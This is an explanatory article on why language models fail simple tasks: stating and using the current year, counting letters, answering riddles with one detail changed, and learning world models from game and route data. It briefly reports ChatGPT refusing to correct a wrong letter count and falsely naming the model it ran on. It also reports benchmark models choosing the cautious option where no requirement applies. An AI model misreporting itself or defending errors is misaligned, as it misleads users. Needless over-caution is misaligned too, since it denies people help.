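A model without the date could still do better than this. Its training data contain plenty of evidence that people use LLMs for a year or more after their cutoff, so it could guess a later year or say that it doesn't know. It could also give more weight to what the user shows it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes giving Gemini 2.5 Pro good evidence that it was 2025. The model accepted the evidence and concluded that he was sending it information from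 the future. It had revised its account of the situation everywhere except the date. (Another user explained that the Gemini website gives the model tools for finding the date, and that Google's developer site does not do so by default.)

Telling a model the date usually helps, but users disagree about how reliably. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a programmer reported in May 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches, and that telling it the date seemed to stop this. In another thread on Google's forum, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), one user says that Gemini accepts a date in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), and another says that this still doesn't work.

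### Knowing the date without using it

Claude correctly gave the date as Thursday, January 15, 2026, which it could only have got from outside its parameters, so a missing date can't explain its "No". One explanation is that a model still favours the years most common in its training text, even when it has been told the date.

The best test of this so far comes from Stanford. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. One was to ask for it directly, with ten different prompts. The other was to have the model continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and see whether it chose a past-tense verb. The year implied by grammar is then the first year $y$ for which

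$$p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})$$

where "past" covers *was* and *were*, and "future" covers *is*, *are* and *will*. Across 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned, this year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

The researchers then told models that the current year was some other year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. They first fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with a system prompt that gave the year. When they changed the year in that prompt, the model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%. Nine models of various sizes from two other families gave mixed results:

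| Model | States the supplied year | Verbs match the supplied year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A system with a single world model of the date would use the same current year for everything. In these models, the year they state and the year implied by their verb tenses are largely separate. Editing the parameters of OLMo2-1B could change either one, but changing one barely affected the other. The two didn't reliably agree more in larger models. The largest Qwen model did much better than the next largest, but the largest Gemma model did worse than the 12B version on both measures.

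The low figures exaggerate the practical problem, though. Most of the 351 years are far from any a user would supply, and failing to write as if it were 1923 is somewhat excusable. A deployed model needs to shift by only one or two years. When van Adrichem and colleagues told OLMo2-1B that it was 2029, its verbs shifted to match that year. But when they told it that it was 2017, its verbs matched 2020 instead, and no year they supplied moved the verbs outside the range from 2019 to 2030.

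The study also shows that a small, late part of training determines which year a model gives as the current one. This contradicts a common explanation of date errors, that a model gives the year it has seen most often. In OLMo2's two stages of pretraining, the most common years after the word "In" were 2008 and 2010, but before fine-tuning the models mostly gave later years, and their answers varied between prompts. After fine-tuning they all gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers shifted every year in those data by a fixed amount, the models' answers shifted too.

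Training still biases a model's answers somewhat even when it is given the date. Without the special fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B answered 1992 on average when told it was 1988, and 2039 when told it was 2041. Both answers lean towards 2023. Its stated years were off by 6.82 years on average, and fine-tuning with a dated system prompt cut this error to 0.45 years. Developers can therefore train away the bias when the task is to state the year.

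Training a model to use the year is harder, and "Is 2027 next year?" tests that ability. Hardly anyone wrote that 2027 was next year before 2026, so almost every sentence in the training data that related 2027 to the present would have placed it at least two years away. This could make "No" more likely even when the model has the date in its prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether this pattern caused the January errors, but it would explain why ChatGPT and Claude made the same one.

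*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, a LessWrong post, reports related examples. Models answer "Yes" to the title question and also when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. People take "December" to mean the most recent one. GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini apparently did not, although the author ran few systematic tests. The questions never mention the current year, so a model has to supply it. They also ask for a one-word answer, which leaves no room for reasoning before the answer.

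### The first word

Before choosing each token of an answer, an LLM reads back what it has already written. The probability of a whole answer $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$ is

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

When a model opens its answer with "Yes" or "No", it chooses that word before writing down the current year or adding one to it. After "No", the most natural continuation is "2027 is not next year", because writers who begin with "No" rarely go on to agree.

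Claude's answer denied that 2027 was next year, gave the date, and then correctly derived that next year would be 2027. Only then did it correct the initial denial. ChatGPT's answer was much the same. The overview that Futurism got also began with the denial and had the current year right, but it changed the arithmetic to fit the denial, giving 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after.

This explains how one wrong word can spoil an answer, but not why "No" came first. That still requires another cause, such as a missing date or a bias from the training text. The explanation does suggest that having the model state the date and work out next year before answering would help. Reasoning models do something like this by default.

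It also affects scoring. ChatGPT and Claude would both fail if a tester marked the first word, and both would pass if the tester marked the final answer. Marking the final answer is fairer for a user who reads to the end, but a program that reads only the first word would get the wrong answer.

### Controlled tests of date reasoning

Some researchers blame the way models receive dates. An LLM's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may turn 20250312 (March 12, 2025) into 202, 503 and 12, of which only the last is a real part of the date. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tested how much this matters with 6,500 questions in 21 date formats. Some asked for a fact tied to a date, some asked whether two differently written dates were the same, and others required arithmetic, such as finding the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. (They accepted two answers to that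 one, since 5/4 can be April or May.)

They scored how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date with

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the year, month or day is split and otherwise 0, and $d$ is 1 if a separator such as a slash is lost. $N - N_b$ is the number of tokens beyond what a clean split needs, and $\theta$ measures how different the resulting tokens are from the clean ones. Higher scores correlated with lower accuracy (−0.61 across six models and four historical periods). The researchers reported accuracy losses of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates. GPT-4o-mini was 70.5% accurate on dates from 2010 to 2025 but 58.2% accurate on later ones.

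Splitting may not be the main reason for that drop, because unusual dates are also rare in the training text. A model could do badly on the year 2121 simply because its training text rarely mentions that year.

On date arithmetic, scores within the Qwen2.5 family rose from 31.3% with 0.5 billion parameters to 51.4% with 14 billion. But OLMo-2-7B, at half the size of the largest Qwen model, scored 64.7%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 56.7%. The researchers also used linear probes to find how early in the network a model can recognise that two differently written dates are the same. For dates before 2010, the 7B Qwen model needed 14% of its layers and the 0.5B model needed half. The researchers conclude that larger models repair split dates faster. That conclusion doesn't hold for the dates people use most, those from 2010 to 2025. For these, the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models all needed between 57% and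 61% of their layers, and the 0.5B model never recognised that the dates were the same.

A follow-up paper, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), makes splitting an even less likely cause of the January errors. It uses 15,000 questions, translated and reformatted from 750 English ones, about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. The questions are in five languages, and some use dates in the Islamic (Hijri) and Chinese lunar calendars. The more a model's tokeniser split dates, the worse the model did at date arithmetic in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89). The correlation was only −0.17 in English, where year numbers are among the most familiar dates.

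In English, accuracy followed the models' internal representations more closely. Bhatia and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read years, months and days from a model's internal state, and the probe's performance correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.77. This fits the idea that a model needs an orderly internal timeline to calculate with dates, but a correlation across about 20 models doesn't prove it.

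Their ranking of models needs more caution. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged 59.2% across the languages, close to GPT-4o's 62.7%, while Qwen 3 with 14 billion got 16.8%, well below the 41.5% of its own 4B version. The researchers take such reversals to mean that training and tokenisation matter more than size. But they asked for direct answers without written reasoning, and Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS 20B, which also scored very low, are built to reason first. Some of those failures may have more to do with the format than with dates. (OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B also have identical scores in all five languages, which looks like a copying error.)

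A third of the English questions came from Test of Time, a larger benchmark with 46,480 questions about event order and date arithmetic. Some of its questions use invented names such as "E15" so that a model can't answer from memory. Bhatia and colleagues removed these names to make the questions sound natural, which also removed that protection.

GPT-4o, from 2024, is the strongest model in either study, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the leading reasoning models of 2026 get dates wrong. They are better evidence of why models make these errors.

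### The same question in January 2027

Each new year creates an unseen variant of the question, because the years in it all move forward by one. Informal versions of this test have already happened several times. A user in the Cursor thread remembers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "2023" in page footers, and its successor Sonnet 4 then put "2024" in its searches. Google fixed its answer to "Is it 2025?" in May 2025, but its overview got "is it 2027 next year" wrong in January 2026.

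Suppose a model has learned the sentence "Yes, 2027 is next year", either because a developer trained it on that sentence or because it picked it up from the many posts correcting Google. The sentence becomes false on January 1, 2027, so a model that memorized it will then get the question wrong, while a model that learned to add one to the current year will still get it right.

| Question in January 2027 | Correct answer | Likely answer from a model that assumes it is still 2026 |
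|---|---|---|
| Is it 2027? | Yes | No |
| Is 2027 next year? | No | Yes |
| Is 2028 next year? | Yes | No |
| What year is next year? | 2028 | 2027 |

A useful test would ask each model all four questions many times, with and without the date, and record both the first word and the final answer. It would need to include questions whose correct answer is "No", because otherwise a model that always says "Yes" would pass. Errors that occur only without the date would suggest a specification problem. If a model still gets the answer wrong when it is told the date and has room to work it out, that would be evidence of a general limitation.

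A developer could prepare a model for the test by training it on the same four questions for every year up to 2050. Some questions should therefore depend on the date without mentioning a year, such as "Who was president in December?"

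## Letter counts and reworded riddles

The word "strawberry" has three r's, but chatbots became notorious in 2024 for counting two. Unlike the answer to the question about next year, this answer never changes, so a developer can correct the error permanently. Asking about any other word then serves as an unseen variant.

### What a model receives instead of letters

An LLM's tokeniser typically cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). The model receives a number for each piece, not the letters. *CUTE* (2024) explains that a model can infer a token's letters only from its training text. To that extent, a wrong count is an error of perception, like misreading a sign that is too far away.

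*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround. The user asks the model first to list the letters in "strawberry" and then to count the r's in the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly with that prompt, because the list puts each letter into the text, where the model can read it.

Tokenisation alone does not explain why models miscount letters. When *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) gave models separate letters from the start, they did no better and sometimes worse. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found only a weak correlation between how a tokeniser splits a word and whether a model counts its letters correctly. The length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more. Tokenisation had a clearer effect when models had to find a letter's position in a word, since they did worse the longer the token containing that letter.

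Models probably have difficulty both identifying the letters in a word and counting them. There is no agreed explanation for the difficulty with counting. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) mentions a mathematical result that the size of certain parts of a transformer limits how many letters it can count, but many models are large enough and still miscount.

Small models may not be counting letters at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

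### From "strawberry" to "cranberry"

Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collected examples of the error in August 2024, when reports about an OpenAI project called Strawberry were also circulating. That project produced o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The *Primer* reports that o1-preview gave the right answer after about 22 seconds by working through the word and then checking itself.

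Progress after that was uneven. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models got the question right when asked directly, but that slight changes to it still led to errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a confusing remark in parentheses. These examples come from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't give an error rate. A month later, Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT, now running GPT-5.2, still counted two r's in the correctly spelled word.

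On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly counted one. A TechRadar reporter tried both words with GPT-5.5 and got three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry" (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass*, 2026).

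This behavior is consistent with a patch. Both outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, but nobody has shown that it did. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* offers screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the question. Models could also have learned the answer from the many web pages about the question.

Neither outlet gives the reasoning setting it used, which matters because a model that spells a word out first has a better chance of counting correctly. Reasoning does not reliably help with every letter task, though. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning clearly helped DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specifically to reason, and made no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it already did almost perfectly. But it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes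 by 6.6 percentage points. Extracting the letters at given positions in a string remained unsolved in all 11 combinations of model and mode.

### Three e's in "seventeen"

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a new model for ChatGPT's voice mode. The same day, a content creator called Husk asked it how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of the correct four, according to *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026).

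Husk posted another attempt on September 13, which Landymore (2026) reported for Futurism two days later in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. This time ChatGPT answered that the word had three e's, a count it reached by spelling the word aloud, letter by letter. Husk objected several times, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

ChatGPT had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that the voice mode still used GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. When Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger a handoff, the employee called it a "good point". If so, the video isn't evidence about GPT-6, but it does show that a user can meet an old error in a product whose developer has much better models.

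The initial "three" could be an error of perception. It is harder to explain the answer that way once ChatGPT had spelled the word. From then on it only had to keep a running count of the e's:

| Letter | s | e | v | e | n | t | e | e | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Few state-tracking tasks are simpler than this, and getting it wrong is a world-model failure, though a very small one. Perception may still play some part, because outsiders can't tell how a voice model represents a letter it has just spoken. But a text model, the base model in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, made the same error when it wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and then counted two r's.

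Counting a double letter once doesn't explain all of the models' wrong answers. It would give three for "seventeen" and two for both "strawberry" and "cranberry", but GPT-Live-1 answered two in July, and 9to5Google got an answer of one for "cranberry".

### Riddles with one detail changed

Models can also go wrong when the text states everything they need. In the surgeon riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version states at the start that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that still answers "the mother" has given the solution to the original riddle.

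River-crossing puzzles allow the same test. In the classic version, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If he has only the goat, one trip is enough, and a model that sends him back and forth has reproduced the old solution. Sotala's sliding puzzle, by contrast, had no famous solution for a model to reproduce.

In the best-known example from 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants in February whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, but the correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question was not adapted from an existing riddle.

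*BrainBench* (2026) proposes that the familiar answer outweighs the detail that changes it, which would explain all three cases. Walking to a nearby destination is usually sensible, and this pattern appears in an enormous number of the texts a model is trained on. The model has also learned that a car wash needs a car, but it doesn't apply that fact here. The models tested in *BrainBench* averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement of this kind.

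In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that sells access to LLMs, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models correctly chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did. Newer and more expensive models were not consistently better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, was right all ten times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong.

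A correct answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. In an earlier single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive", but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

### How strongly distance counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the pull of the familiar answer directly. They gave seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared it with a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance $d$ they calculated

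$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log p(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. If a model understood that the car has to come along, $s$ would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead the two questions gave curves of nearly the same shape:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee shop}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. So the car affected the models' answers, but they weighed it against the short distance when it should have decided the answer by itself. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking didn't change consistently with model size.

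The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right, but it hardly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away ($s = 0.9$), so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. Someone who tested it only on the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the situation. In Wunderlich's test the same model was right only once in ten, so the format of the question matters as well. Li and colleagues describe only how the answers depend on the wording, not what happens inside the models.

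### Original and altered questions compared

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, had already compared altered mathematics problems with the originals. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, cite it among the evidence that high-scoring models can still be brittle when superficial features of a question change. The models tested in *GSM-Symbolic* are long out of date.

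For current models, the most informative comparison is CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions written by Li and colleagues. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit that removes an unstated requirement and so reverses the right answer. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for a vehicle, because a person can carry a lamp. Five trained raters judged every question, and ten models then answered each one seven times, choosing between two options.

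A model that always chose the cautious option, such as driving, would get 100% of the questions with the requirement and none of those without it. Li and colleagues therefore measure what they call selectivity,

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ how often it does so when the requirement is absent. A perfect model has $S = 1$, and one that ignores the requirement has $S = 0$.

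| Model | Correct with requirement | Correct without it | Gap in points | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 11 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 16 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 18 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 17 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 15 | 0.65 |
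| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 11 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 22 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 20 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 6 | 0.87 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures, so they can differ by a point from the columns beside them.)

The gap helps to distinguish a patch from a general repair. If developers had only taught their models to be suspicious of such questions, scores on the questions without the requirement would collapse. Those scores do fall, by more than the human raters' score does, but every model still gets well over half of these questions right. Most of the ability is therefore real, though the models are also somewhat too cautious. GPT-5.4 has the largest gap. It scores 92% on the questions with the requirement, but chooses the cautious option in 31% of those without it.

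The direction of the error also counts against a simple version of *BrainBench*'s explanation. On most of these questions, models apply a requirement that isn't there more often than they miss one that is. The exception is the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. The models noticed the requirement 73% of the time on average for this type, compared with 92% to 100% for the others.

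### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply

Wu and colleagues used longer and harder questions. Each of their 1,145 items is a request for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater, and includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8% and MiniMax-M2.7 lowest at 8.8%, and scores were lower on items with more numbers.

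These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had passed. Models also do better when they are given the right option. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of ten on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of these items, ranking tenth of twelve.

Some models recognised the trap but helped anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognised the trap, but that figure excludes answers in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those refusals lowers the figure to about 56%.

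The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with it, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the plan and the numbers. More than 90% of the answers were right. This is good evidence that the models knew the facts, although it would be stronger if it included the cases in which they had not noticed the problem.

A better prompt might therefore get models to apply what they know. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model was never right when given only the question, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it write down the situation and the task before answering. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured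 Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 on their own with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only between 0% and 30% of the time as part of a long prompt of the kind that commercial products use.

Wu and colleagues also raised scores by telling models to check first whether a task was feasible. But all their questions contain an obstacle, and Jo's question always has the same answer, so an instruction that only made models more cautious would raise scores in both studies.

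Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three such instructions on four models with both halves of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. A further instruction, to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 while hardly changing its score on the questions with a requirement. These results weaken the case for treating the whole failure as a specification problem that the right prompt would solve. They don't refute Jo, whose model always failed the question and so had more room to improve than most of the models here, which already noticed nearly every requirement.

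### Whether the questions are at fault

Some people reply that the questions are bad and the models are answering them sensibly. When Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the car wash question, only 71.5% chose driving. They answered in mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, so some of the others may have been careless. But the question is also odd. Someone who needed to bring the car would hardly ask whether to walk, so a listener might assume that the car is already there or that the person has another reason to go there.

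A stronger version of this reply applies to famous riddles. A surgeon riddle that gives away its own answer looks like a typing error, and its writer probably wanted the solution to the original. People often correct such slips without mentioning them. A model that does the same has not lost track of the situation and may have correctly inferred what the writer meant.

One could test this by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. If it was correcting what it took for a typing error, it should now answer the question as written. If it still answers "the mother", an assumed typing error no longer explains the answer.

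CORE-100 avoids most of the difficulty. Li and colleagues began with 141 candidates and kept a question only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer. Questions about couches and lamps also have no famous original that a model could be restoring. (The raters' own scores are somewhat flattering, because their agreement decided which questions stayed in.)

Yet the models still made the car wash error on these questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues tested versions of the commercial models from July 2026, five months after the car wash question became famous, so any fix for that question, whether from developers or from training data, had not reliably carried over to a very similar one.

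## Models trained from scratch on taxi routes, orbits and board games

Researchers can fully describe a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system, unlike cars and car washes, so they can compare a model's version of it with a complete and correct one. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on nothing but lists of moves, turns or positions. Because they know exactly what the training data were and which rules produced them, they can check whether a model that predicts the next item well has also learned the rules.

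### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one version of a GPT-2-style network on move lists from about 140,000 real games and another on lists from millions of synthetic games. Marcus called their result "alleged".

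Li's team tested whether the network represented the board by using 64 probes, each classifying one square as black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that these probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. But the probes were themselves small neural networks, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires simple read-outs. Linear probes did little better than chance.

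Neel Nanda and colleagues largely solved this problem by instead using linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes made errors on fewer than 10% of squares. The network had apparently represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers make a causal intervention: they alter the internal board and check whether the moves change to match, as Karvonen did with his chess models. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, report that both Othello teams argued for a causal link between the internal board and the moves, and that a later analysis found the network's model of the board to be fragmented.

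That analysis, a 2024 LessWrong post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, attributes the network's play to many local rules instead of one general procedure. One such rule might settle the colour of one square after one particular move. The post doesn't contradict the probe results, because enough local rules will produce the right board most of the time, but they can fail in positions they don't cover.

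Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model produced an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Versions trained from scratch on all the real games did so 3.6% to 5.7% of the time. When these versions had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates on real games rose to between 22% and 28%.

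Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' internal states were very similar after a linear translation from one model to another. For GPT-2 and Bart trained on synthetic games, the similarity was 93 out of 100. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The result shows that different models organise Othello games in similar ways, but two networks that had learned the same local rules would also be similar.

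### Why legal moves are not enough

A model can nearly always choose legal moves without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

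Their stricter tests apply to any world that is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning it has a finite set of states and fixed rules for which moves each state allows and which state each move leads to. Most board games fit this description, and so does driving around a city. The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows that for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a world, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

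For example, suppose four junctions lie on a two-way street running from west to east, and every ride starts at junction A.

```
A ----- B ----- C ----- D
```

| Junction | Legal next turns | Is "east, east" legal from here? |
|---|---|---|
| A | east | yes |
| B | east, west | yes |
| C | east, west | no |
| D | west | no |

The first test, compression, checks whether a model treats different routes to the same place alike. The routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so the same continuations should be possible after each. A model fails if it allows "east, east" after the first route but not the second, even if its next turn is legal both times.

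The second test, distinction, checks whether a model tells different places apart. The route "east" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. Both junctions have the same legal next turns, so a model that treats them as the same mid-street junction will never produce an illegal next turn at either. But it will be wrong about the continuation "east, east" at one of them, because that continuation is legal only from B.

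Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of cases in which they find no difference after sampling 30 continuations. They score distinction by precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

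Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. They trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each model received the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, but never a map.

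| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect.)

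All three models scored well in the first two columns, but those scores don't establish that a model has learned the map. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of unseen start and destination pairs, yet it gave different continuations in nine out of ten cases where two routes had led to the same place. The random-walk model told places apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so the inconsistencies appeared later in the route.

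To make these errors visible, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their program added false streets only when real ones could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random deviations from a correct map. Both maps were reconstructed from routes, and nobody has found the model's map inside the network.

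The researchers then forced the models to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn that it had ranked lowest. A valid way to the destination always remained. With a 1% chance of a detour at every turn, valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance they fell to 6%. (This appears to be the experiment that Quanta Magazine described as closing 1% of the streets.)

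Although 66% of the shortest-path model's routes were still valid, it probably failed on most of those that included a detour. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and if the test routes were similar, only about a third of them would have included any detours. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 93% of its routes valid when half of the turns were detours.

Some of the shortest-path model's low scores may arise because its training never rewarded it for giving any probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. Such a turn can fall below the 1% threshold even if the model represents the streets correctly. Balogh and Jelasity also criticise the threshold as ad hoc, but the detour results don't depend on it and show the same ranking.

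The random-walk model also had far more training data, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest-path model. But the amount of data alone is a poor explanation for its better handling of detours, because the model trained with simulated traffic had 1.7 billion tokens and many more parameters than the shortest-path model, yet did no better on detours. More varied routes probably helped more than additional routes of the same kind.

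Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the original Othello networks. The network trained on real games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and made almost no errors on distinction. Even when half of the synthetic network's moves were replaced by other legal ones, at least 97% of its games stayed legal. The synthetic network's results are good evidence against Marcus's claim that such systems never learn proper models of anything. Its training gave it no information about Othello except which moves might come next, yet it passed a test designed to expose a missing world model.

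(Synthetic games may not deserve all the credit, since the synthetic network saw many more games. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments with only 20,000 games, all seven models trained from scratch made fewer illegal moves on real games than on synthetic ones. Each was tested on games like those it had learned from, and real games are presumably more predictable.)

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

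A model may predict the world well and still be unable to answer other questions about it. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he knew that it moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a force between the sun and the planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't.

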